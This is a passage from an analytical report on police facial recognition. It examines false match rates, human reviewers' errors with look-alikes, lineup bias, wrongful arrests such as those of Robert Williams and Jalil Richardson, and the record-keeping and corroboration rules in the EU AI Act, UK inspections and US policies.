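Poor pictures can also raise the false match rate at the same threshold. In one of Grother's examples, a face picture of 32 by 24 pixels got a high score against a picture of someone else. He also shows that false matches become more common as a face turns away from the camera. If a blurred picture made false matches ten times as likely, the search of 40 million images would return 400 false matches instead of 40.

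The false match rate varies even among good photographs. Grother reports results for one algorithm whose threshold was meant to give a rate of about 1 in 33,000. For pairs of men aged 20 to 35 from the same region of the world, the actual rate ranged from 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,550, depending on the region.

Poor pictures also affect the operator. Forensic guidance says that face recognition typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes. Merino and colleagues asked 100 people to compare clear mugshots with shrunken ones. With 10 pixels between the eyes, people were right 50.7 per cent of the time, and with five pixels 35.9 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Their average confidence was still 77 per cent at 10 pixels and 70.7 per cent at five. In the Williams case, the police image analyst noted that the query image was poor but still reported several features that matched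 Williams's photograph.

NIST found that for at least 5 per cent of images, the right person often came first but with a score so low that a stranger could equally have received it. Software often needs human help with these images.

### How 801 reviewers handled the software's mistakes

In October 2026, Edakoth and colleagues published an experiment that measured how well people catch false matches from four commercial face algorithms. They used clear, front-facing photographs of 2,087 people, which gave almost nine million comparisons across the four algorithms. For each algorithm, they found the score thresholds that gave false match rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. These thresholds divided the pairs of different people into three bands, and the researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band. They added the three same-person pairs with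 the lowest scores above the strictest threshold.

The researchers did not train the 801 reviewers. Each reviewer judged the 12 pairs for one algorithm without seeing its scores or decisions. The reviewers accepted 67 per cent of the correct pairs, and the table shows how often they accepted the wrong ones. The middle percentage in the table is calculated from the published d' and c.

| Wrong pairs that scored between the thresholds for | Wrong pairs accepted | d' | c |
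|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

The sensitivity figures agree with the acceptance rates. With a hit rate of 0.67, d' is 1.81 when the false-alarm rate is 0.085 and about 1.25 when it is 0.21. At one point the paper says that detection rates "dropped by more than half", but in its data detection fell from about 91 to 79 per cent, while the number of missed errors more than doubled.

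A simple explanation for the fall in c is that reviewers kept the same cut-off and more of the wrong pairs looked similar enough to pass it. This is simpler than Edakoth and colleagues' interpretation, which is that reviewers became more willing to accept the most similar pairs. Reviewers saw all the pairs in random order and didn't know which band each came from. The same hit rate also goes into all three values of c, so c has to fall when false alarms rise.

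Loosening the threshold to make the reviewers' job easier would be a mistake, because they would accept more false matches overall. Out of a million comparisons between strangers, a threshold of 1 in 1,000 lets through 1,000 false matches. About 900 fall in the easiest band, 90 in the middle band and nine in the hardest, and one scores above all three. At the rates in the table, reviewers would accept almost 90 of the 1,000. A threshold of 1 in 100,000 lets through ten false matches, of which they would accept two or three.

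Even a strict threshold is inadequate for a large database. Suppose a search of 40 million images, at a false match rate of one in a million, returns 40 strangers. All 40 would be above the hardest band in the experiment. If reviewers accepted 21 per cent of them, they would accept about eight wrong people from one search. Edakoth and colleagues expect reviewers to do even worse at stricter settings.

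### Differences between algorithms

On their own, the four algorithms had similar error rates, but reviewers caught some algorithms' mistakes more easily than others'. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the published d' and c.

| Algorithm | Wrong pairs accepted, easiest band | Wrong pairs accepted, hardest band | d', hardest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 16% | 1.31 |
| B | 7% | 24% | 1.19 |
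| C | 11% | 29% | 1.06 |
| D | 10% | 17% | 1.44 |

An agency that relies on human review might therefore prefer algorithm D to C. The difference may arise because some algorithms use much the same features as people do. Their mistakes would then fool people too, whereas the mistakes of an algorithm that uses other features may look obviously wrong.

However, each figure for wrong pairs depends on just three pairs of faces. About 200 people judged each set, so the estimate is precise for those pairs, but it is weak evidence about the algorithm's other mistakes. One unusually convincing pair of strangers could account for much of the gap between C and D. An agency would need to test many more pairs before choosing software on this basis.

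The experiment differed from police work in other ways. Reviewers had no time limit and saw good photographs, which should have helped them. But they judged the most similar pairs in each band, so they might do better with typical false matches. Nine of the 12 pairs were false matches, which may have made reviewers more inclined to answer "different people". They also judged one pair at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how they would cope with a list of look-alikes.

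### Newer software can make the operator's task harder

Argueta and colleagues report that *Are contemporary facial recognition algorithms making human facial comparison performance worse?* (Clothier, Michalski and colleagues, 2024) compared candidate lists from older software with lists from newer software based on deep neural networks. With the newer lists, people were less likely to pick the right person when that person was on the list, and less likely to reject the whole list when the person was absent.

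Better software makes look-alikes harder to reject because it finds closer ones. Weaker software may rank a stranger highly because the lighting or the angle of the head is similar, and a person can still tell that the faces differ. Software that ignores lighting and head angle fills the list with people whose faces are alike.

Newer software can still help an agency find more of the people it is looking for. Suppose, with invented figures, that older software lists the right person in 70 per cent of searches for people on file, and the operator recognises 70 per cent of those listed. The agency finds 49 in every 100. If newer software lists 95 per cent and the operator recognises only 62 per cent of those, the agency finds 59. But when the right person isn't on file, newer software shows the operator more convincing strangers, so the operator is more likely to accept an innocent look-alike.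 An agency that measures only how many people it finds would not detect this increase in false matches.

### When a witness sees the look-alike

Police sometimes put the candidate's picture in a photo lineup and show it to a witness. If the software picked a stranger because he looks like the culprit, a witness who remembers the culprit may pick him for the same reason, so the witness's choice may not be independent evidence.

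Porcha Woodruff's arrest over a carjacking in Detroit shows how this can happen. A search with a surveillance picture returned an old booking photograph of her. For the lineup, which Argueta and colleagues reproduce, police instead used an old driver's licence photograph, although they could have used a newer one, and the victim picked her. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description didn't mention a pregnancy. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. Indiana now bars lineups based on a face search alone.

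In July 2026, Argueta and colleagues published an experiment that tested whether a larger database makes such errors more likely. They used mugshots of Black men and chose eight to play the culprit. For each one, an algorithm searched sets of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images for the most similar stranger. As the set grew, the average similarity between culprit and stranger rose from 0.18 to 0.25 to 0.41, on a scale where identical representations score 1.

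The 104 participants, all students, first studied a photograph of the culprit. They then had to sort eight other pictures correctly into those that showed him and those that didn't. After a one-minute break, they saw a lineup of six photographs, one at a time. It contained either the culprit or one of the three strangers, along with five fillers, people whom police know to be innocent. Every lineup for a given culprit used the same fillers. Participants could say that the culprit was absent, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

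| Suspect in the lineup | Suspect picked | Filler picked | Nobody picked | Confidence when picking someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% | 7.46 |
| Stranger from 500 images | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% | 5.80 |
| Stranger from 5,000 images | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% | 5.44 |
| Stranger from 24,000 images | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% | 6.18 |

Participants picked the stranger from the largest set more than twice as often as either of the other two strangers, and both differences were statistically significant. They picked the strangers from the two smaller sets about 1.3 times as often as the average filler, but the one from the largest set 2.4 times as often, so he stood out unfairly from the rest of the lineup.

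Choosing fillers who look more like the stranger would make him stand out less. But Argueta and colleagues cite a concern that very similar fillers lead witnesses to pick them more often, which could also make it harder to recognise a real culprit.

Participants also picked more fillers in lineups with the stranger from the largest set. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that something besides the stranger's resemblance may have affected their choices. The researchers ran these lineups only in a second phase, with two of the original six culprits replaced, so different faces or participants who were more willing to pick someone may explain part of the increase.

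The evidence on confidence is weaker than the paper's summary implies. Participants who picked someone were significantly more confident when the stranger came from a database of 24,000 images than when he came from one of 5,000, but not significantly more than when he came from one of 500. These averages also include people who picked a filler, so they don't show how confident people were when they picked the stranger.

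The students in the experiment had just sorted photographs, whereas a crime victim may have seen a face briefly and under stress. The database in the Williams case was also about 2,000 times as large as the biggest one in the experiment. Argueta and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger in databases of that size. That seems likely, but a test with 24,000 images can't show how much stronger it would be.

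### Do trained examiners solve the problem?

Trained people do much better than the untrained reviewers in these experiments. In a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues, 87 professionals, 13 super-recognisers (people with exceptional natural ability at recognising faces) and two untrained groups, one of them students, judged 20 very difficult pairs of faces. *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes* (2018), an article on the news site Route Fifty, reports average error rates of over 30 per cent for the students and under 10 per cent for the professionals. Nine of the 87 professionals got a perfect score. The super-recognisers did about as well as the professional examiners, so selecting talented people may work as well as training them.

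Forensic examiners and professional teams still did better than untrained participants when one face in each pair wore a mask. *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage* (Noyes, 2025) reports this result from a test of 61 examiners and 39 teams.

But examiners still need a usable picture. Merino and colleagues describe an experiment by Norell and colleagues in which 17 forensic experts compared studio photographs with surveillance pictures. The experts were 94 to 99 per cent accurate with the best pictures but only 45 to 54 per cent accurate with the worst. Experts also have difficulty with look-alikes from a large database. Even the specialist examiners in the Australian passport experiment got about three lists in ten wrong.

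Good pictures give examiners an advantage over the software. The National Academies explain that algorithms usually shrink a face to between 112 and 256 pixels across, which is too small to show skin pores and often too small to show scars or moles. An examiner looking at the original can rule someone out because a mole appears in only one of the pictures. This is especially useful with look-alikes, since the software selected them for their similarity in everything except those details.

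### Combining human and machine judgments

Phillips and colleagues also combined the examiners' ratings with the scores of four algorithms. NIST, which took part in the study, reports that one examiner and the best algorithm together were more accurate than two examiners together. The researchers did not test this in real casework.

Combining works best when the two judges make different mistakes. If their errors are independent and each judgment gets the right weight, their joint sensitivity is:

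combined d' = √(d'₁² + d'₂²)

Two judges with a d' of 1.24 each would reach 1.75 together. In Phillips's study, the algorithm could contribute fully because it had not chosen the pairs. After a database search, every candidate has a high score because the software selected candidates by score. The scores may therefore be of little help in identifying the right one. If the software's d' among those candidates were only 0.3, combining it with a reviewer's 1.24 would give 1.28.

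*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions on human decisions* notes that earlier research on combined judgments did not separate false matches from missed ones. The gains it found probably came mostly from missed matches, where the software fails to recognise someone because of an injury or a poor picture and a person can see why. Those gains wouldn't help an operator reject a stranger who looks like the person being searched for.

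Combining separate judgments is also different from showing an operator the software's answer, which Carragher and Hancock (2022) tested in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*. Participants improved when they saw the answers of a simulated face recognition system, but they remained less accurate than the system alone. They overruled many of its correct answers and often failed to correct its mistakes, even when its only mistakes were on pairs that more than 89 per cent of people normally judge correctly.

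A second algorithm might be a better check on the first if it works differently. In the Williams case, police software ran two algorithms. Williams was ninth on one algorithm's candidate list and absent from the other's. The second algorithm was older, which may explain the difference, but the disagreement was still a reason for caution.

### What the operator would need to know

A search report could state the size of the database and the threshold, but operators would then have to do the arithmetic themselves. It would be more useful to tell them how often a search for someone who isn't on file returns a stranger with a score at least as high as this candidate's:

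chance of such a stranger = 1 − (1 − false match rate at this score)^database size

If one in a hundred million strangers would reach a given score, the chance that at least one stranger in the database reaches it is about 1 in 4,200 for 24,000 images and 1 in 3 for 40 million. The score on the screen is the same in both cases. An agency shouldn't rely on this calculation alone, because the false match rate changes with picture quality and demographic group. It could run test searches with pictures of people known not to be on file, reduced to the quality of the query image, and record the highest score each time. This would show how often a search returns a score that high when the right person isn't on file. The probability that the candidate is wrong also depends on how likely the right person was to be on file.

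The system should show picture quality separately, for instance as the number of pixels between the eyes and the angle of the face. It could then warn the operator when people do no better than guessing with pictures of that quality. The report should also link to the original images at full size, so the operator can look for details the software didn't use.

When the database holds several pictures of a candidate, the report could show how each one ranked. Argueta and colleagues cite research suggesting that a match is more doubtful if the candidate's other pictures don't also rank near the top. Showing these rankings would have raised a question about Williams, because his expired driver's licence photograph ranked ninth but his current one, which was also in the database, did not make the list.

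Nobody seems to have tested whether showing operators this information helps them reject look-alikes. Edakoth and colleagues deliberately withheld all information about the algorithms, and the lineup experiment varied database size but didn't test a warning about it. A warning that one search in three returns a stranger who matches equally well might make operators look harder for differences, or it might only make them reject more candidates, both right and wrong. A trial could show two groups the same candidates, warn only one group, and compare their hit rates and false alarms.

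## What police practice and the law require to be shown and recorded

In police work, one person usually checks the candidate list and another acts on the result. In the British procedure POST describes, software compares a picture from a security camera or phone with more than 16.5 million facial records in the Police National Database and lists the most similar. An operator verifies any match before an investigating officer receives it. In the United States, the investigator may then show the candidate's photograph to a witness and ask a judge for an arrest warrant. Each person relies on the information the previous one passed on, and in several wrongful arrests very little was passed on.

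### Robert Williams: ninth of 243

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a search with a picture from a boutique's surveillance footage. The search returned 243 candidates, and the examiner chose the ninth, according to Argueta and colleagues. His absence from the second algorithm's list and the missing current licence photograph were better warnings than his rank. Ninth place is only a weak reason for doubt on its own, since many of the matches that operators confirmed in South Wales also ranked below first.

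A witness then picked Williams from a photo lineup. The other photographs would have been fillers, not the eight images the software had rated as more similar to the culprit.

The examiner could have told the investigator about Williams's rank, the second algorithm and the missing newer photograph in one line of the report. Police could also have compared the surveillance pictures with a recent photograph of him before the arrest. Instead, as Jones recounts in *The Face of Criminality* (2026), they held him overnight and then showed him two of the pictures. "No, this is not me," he said. The query image was so poor that an earlier comparison might have been inconclusive, but an inconclusive result would have been a reason not to arrest him.

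### Jalil Richardson: an "85 percent match"

In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville, Florida, unknowingly bought a stolen car from someone he had met in a supermarket car park. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that investigators ran surveillance footage through image-recognition software, which flagged Jalil Richardson as an 85 per cent match. They then showed photo lineups to a witness and the witness's brother, which probably produced the two eyewitness identifications that prosecutors later cited.

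Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time cards showed he was at work when the car changed hands. A call to his employer would have exposed the error. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

The figure of 85 per cent gave the investigators little to check. It is not the probability that the match was right, and nobody can tell how unusual it was without the threshold, the size of the database and the other candidates' scores. It is also unclear which pictures were compared. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* cites a television report that a deputy matched the footage against a fake Georgia identity card from the sale. If so, the 85 per cent described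 how closely the seller resembled the photograph on the card, and somebody still had to connect the card to Richardson. A record of the two pictures would show whether this is what happened.

Two identifications can be weaker support than they seem, because the resemblance that misleads the software can also mislead witnesses. The ACLU raises another problem in its lawsuit for Robert Dillon, the Florida man arrested after a "93% match". It objects, as quoted by Reason, that police choose the other people in a lineup for their resemblance to the candidate rather than to the culprit. The candidate may then be the only one who closely resembles the person the witness saw, as in the lineup experiment by Argueta and colleagues.

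The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that it was wrong to assume the face search had been the deciding factor in Richardson's arrest. The lineups were the only other investigative step Reason could identify.

### What reaches the judge

A judge who issues a warrant depends on the investigator's written account, which may not mention a face search. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* describes such a case from Florence, Kentucky, where a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque with a fake Texas driver's licence in August 2024. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a picture from the bank's cameras through face-recognition software, which linked it to a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio and to a Facebook profile under another name. In the criminal complaint, Kilmer wrote that he had found the photograph with "investigative tools" and that the man in it matched the man in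 the video.

Police arrested Osorio in January 2025 and held him for about two weeks. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had been working in Nebraska. In images in the court file, he and the suspect are both Black men with facial hair, but their heads, haircuts, features and complexions differ. A judge would have learned more from seeing the two pictures side by side than from reading the words "investigative tools".

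Osorio sued the detective, and in November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, let the case go ahead. Meredith held that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). An arrest needs probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the person committed the crime, and a detective can't leave that assessment to software.

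The detective's silence about the search also mattered, because an apparently valid warrant normally protects an officer against a claim of false arrest unless the officer obtained it with knowingly or recklessly misleading statements. Kilmer also argued that no earlier case had declared such an arrest unconstitutional. Meredith replied that any reasonable officer would have known better, and compared unquestioning trust in face recognition to trust in a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, though he accepted that the software was probably more reliable. At this early stage of the case, the judge had to treat Osorio's version of events as true, and evidence from the detective could still change the outcome.

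Police investigating a murder in Cleveland, Ohio, had no usable picture of the killer's face, so they ran a face search on footage of a man with a similar build and clothing, recorded elsewhere six days later. Clearview AI's software returned eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that detectives then applied for a search warrant without mentioning the face search, the other people it had returned or Clearview's warning that its results are not admissible in court. The trial judge excluded the evidence, but an appeals court reversed his decision in September 2025, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*.

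Leaving out the search also affects the defence, whose lawyer may not know about it and so can't ask who else was on the list. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* warns that a phrase such as "subsequent investigation" can hide an algorithm's part in identifying a suspect.

### What the people who use a match have to be told

In November 2026, the British policing inspectorate HMICFRS published a report on retrospective facial recognition, which searches with pictures taken earlier instead of live video. According to its summary, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a possible match through other enquiries. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* adds that inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers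 had relied too heavily on the technology and taken inappropriate action.

A Home Office survey published at the same time suggests that the problem isn't limited to beginners. It covered 779 users of the Police National Database, or 13 per cent of those eligible. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that roughly a third wrongly believed that a match meets the legal requirements for evidence of identification, or were unsure. Nearly two thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year. The respondents may not be typical, but they use the database, and an investigator who only receives the results may know less.

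Big Brother Watch, a group that campaigns against surveillance and criticises this technology, gives the most direct account of how officers read scores. According to its summary of the inspectorate's report, some officers treated the software's "probability scoring" as entirely accurate and made no further enquiries. The score measures similarity, but the group calls it a probability. If campaigners who study these systems make that mistake, busy officers can easily make it too.

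The European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to explain more. These systems include remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, usually from a distance, by comparing them with a reference database. Under Article 13, the developer must give instructions to the organisation that uses the system, covering its accuracy, what can affect that accuracy and, where applicable, how to interpret its results. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much and disregard a result.

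These duties do not apply yet. An amending law has postponed the high-risk rules, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The rules will apply to remote biometric identification from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws from 2 August 2028.

Neither article prescribes what the screen must show. A system could apparently comply while displaying a match without its rank, the threshold or the number of other candidates. The instructions go to the police force as a whole, so an investigator who receives only a name may never see them.

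### What the records have to contain

Article 12 of the AI Act is more specific about records. For remote biometric identification, the system must be able to log at least:

- when each use started and ended
- the reference database that it searched
- the input, such as a photograph, for which the search led to a match
- the people who verified the result

In Williams's case, such a log would have identified the database, the surveillance picture and the examiner. It might not have included the other 242 candidates, the second algorithm's list or the examiner's reasons. In a dispute over an "85 percent match", it would include the query image but no explanation of the 85 percent figure.

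The Act generally requires organisations to keep these logs for at least six months, which may be too short. In Dillon's case, police ran the search in December 2023 and arrested him in August 2024, eight months later. A log kept for only the minimum period would have been gone before he could ask for it. Article 26 partly makes up for this by requiring police to document each retrospective search in the case file.

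The record should also include the threshold, because police can change it. Biometric Update reports that police raised the threshold for Police National Database searches after NPL found in 2024 that the searches returned more false matches for some demographic groups. The change reduced both false and successful matches, and police lowered the threshold again in November 2024 after feedback from forces. Searches with the same picture a few weeks apart could therefore have returned different lists. The inspectorate could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

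Inspectors found that some custody pictures remained searchable after police should have deleted them, so someone could become a candidate because of one of those pictures. To reveal this, a record could include the candidate's picture, the date police took it and the date they were due to delete it, as well as the name of the database.

British forces already have to audit 1 per cent of their search records, but only 12 of the 43 forces in England and Wales could show that they had done so, according to police chiefs' figures reported by LBC. Two had audited the correct number and ten had audited more. Of the rest, seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who couldn't access the database, and 22 had sent an incomplete return or none.

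Even a thorough audit of 1 per cent of searches can miss a lot in a small force. If officers act on an uncorroborated match after one search in 200, a force that audits ten of its 1,000 searches a year has about a 5 per cent chance of finding any such case. A force that audits 250 of 25,000 searches has a 71 per cent chance. Small forces would need to audit a larger share of their searches.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has also asked police to keep clearer records of what personal information they use, where it comes from, how they use it and who they share it with (Infosecurity Magazine, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*). Compliance was better for live face recognition than for retrospective searches.

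A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet directs agencies to keep records of all face-recognition examinations and links this duty to the rules on exculpatory evidence (evidence that favours the accused). A candidate list can be exculpatory because it may include someone who looks more like the culprit than the defendant does.

The Eurasia Review opinion piece *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* proposes a fuller case file. The file would include the query image, the candidate list where the law allows, the search conditions and known limitations, the reviewer's judgment, and every later step based on the result. A judge or defence lawyer could then trace a suspect's name back to the pictures.

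### What else is needed before anyone acts

A complete record helps people find an error afterwards, but it doesn't prevent a wrongful arrest. Article 14 of the AI Act tries to catch errors earlier by requiring at least two competent people to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a mistake can lead to someone losing their freedom.

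A second reviewer may also add less protection than it seems. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, reviewers accepted 21 per cent of the most similar wrong pairs. If two reviewers made independent mistakes, both would accept such a pair about 4 per cent of the time. But reviewers tend to make the same mistake on a convincing look-alike, as four experts did with Mayfield's print, and a second reviewer who knows the first one's answer may agree with it for that reason.

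Other rules therefore ask for evidence that doesn't come from comparing faces. The table sets out the main ones.

| Rule | Before a lineup | Before an arrest or warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Detroit settlement, 2024 | A basis other than the face search alone | Independent, reliable evidence besides the search and the lineup |
| Indiana law, 2026 | Other evidence that the suspect committed the crime | Not covered by the lineup rule |
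| Kentucky ruling, 2026 | Not at issue | Corroboration of the software's result |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Confirmation by two people, unless an exception applies | The same, and police may not rely solely on the search result |
| UK police practice | No separate rule reported | Further enquiries by the investigator |

Detroit's rules come from the settlement of Williams's lawsuit against the city. Eurasia Review reports that detectives must document the independent evidence and have a supervisor review it. A lineup identification doesn't count as independent if the face search supplied the suspect, so the evidence prosecutors cited against Richardson would not be enough for a warrant in Detroit.

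Indiana's law applies earlier, barring police who have used face recognition to identify a suspect from holding a lineup without "other evidence, in addition to the use of facial recognition technology". Argueta and colleagues think such a law might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests. But the provision they quote doesn't specify how strong the other evidence must be, so a lenient court might accept a vague match in height and build. The Detroit rule requires reliable evidence but lets the police judge first whether it is reliable.

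Eurasia Review suggests testing the strength of a case by removing the name that the algorithm supplied and asking what still connects the person to the crime. In Richardson's case, according to published accounts, almost nothing would have remained. The investigator also has to look for evidence that points away from the suspect. According to the complaint quoted in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, the officers in Dillon's case "built a case to confirm" the result. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) describes two leads they allegedly passed over. The restaurant manager had recognised the culprit as a regular customer, and the culprit was collecting an order placed in advance, which could have led police to an account and a payment card.

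Police need other evidence even when the software and the operator are both right. Biometric Update reports that a man used a dating app to contact an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl, and sent the officer two pictures copied from another man's Facebook page. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched with these pictures and arrested the man they showed. The search had apparently found the right face, so a careful comparison would only have confirmed the result. To avoid the mistake, police needed evidence of who was using the account.

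### Leads that turn into arrests

Police defend face searches as a quick way to find people to investigate. The UK government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) reports that searches identified 127 suspects after the riots of August 2024, and that a burglar identified by a search admitted to 79 break-ins. In another case, police had a name within ten minutes of a search and made an arrest within 24 hours. The factsheet calls a match only one piece of intelligence in a wider investigation. HMICFRS also considers the technology valuable when police use it properly, and notes that it has reduced the need to publish suspects' pictures in the media.

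These are individual successes, chosen by supporters of the technology. British police now request more than 300,000 retrospective searches a year, but the inspectorate found that forces generally couldn't show that the searches had improved their performance. Forces haven't recorded enough to tell whether the searches help.

Critics reply that police already call the results leads and make wrongful arrests anyway. Florence's police policy did not allow a face match to establish probable cause without further investigation. Discussing Dillon's case, Jacksonville's sheriff said he would probably kick a detective out of his office for offering a face match as probable cause, yet his office arrested Richardson. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the Florida database used in Dillon's case, insists that results are never "matches" and blames a "people problem".

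A police officer in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's system flagged him as a man banned from the premises, even though Killinger was carrying several identity documents in a different name from the banned man's. The officer speculated that Killinger had accomplices at the state's motor vehicle department. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer later testified that such an arrest required corroboration and that there had been none.

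The ACLU has counted at least 15 people in the United States whom police have wrongfully arrested since 2019 after a false face match. That is few compared with the number of searches, but the count includes only cases that became public, so it doesn't give an error rate. An error rate also depends on whether errors are divided by faces scanned or by alerts. Police in Western Australia reported eight incorrect alerts in a live trial, which is 0.0009 per cent of the 905,000 faces scanned but 3.8 per cent of the 209 alerts. Neither percentage measures how often a false alert led police to stop or arrest someone.

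Some critics want police to stop using the technology, including Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, who calls it "simply too dangerous". The cases more strongly support the narrower conclusion that a warning on a result doesn't protect anyone if an investigator can ignore it and still get a warrant. Rules like Detroit's should work better because a supervisor has to see the other evidence first. A study could test this by comparing the city's warrant applications from before and after 2024, if both sets of files show which suspects were found through a face search.
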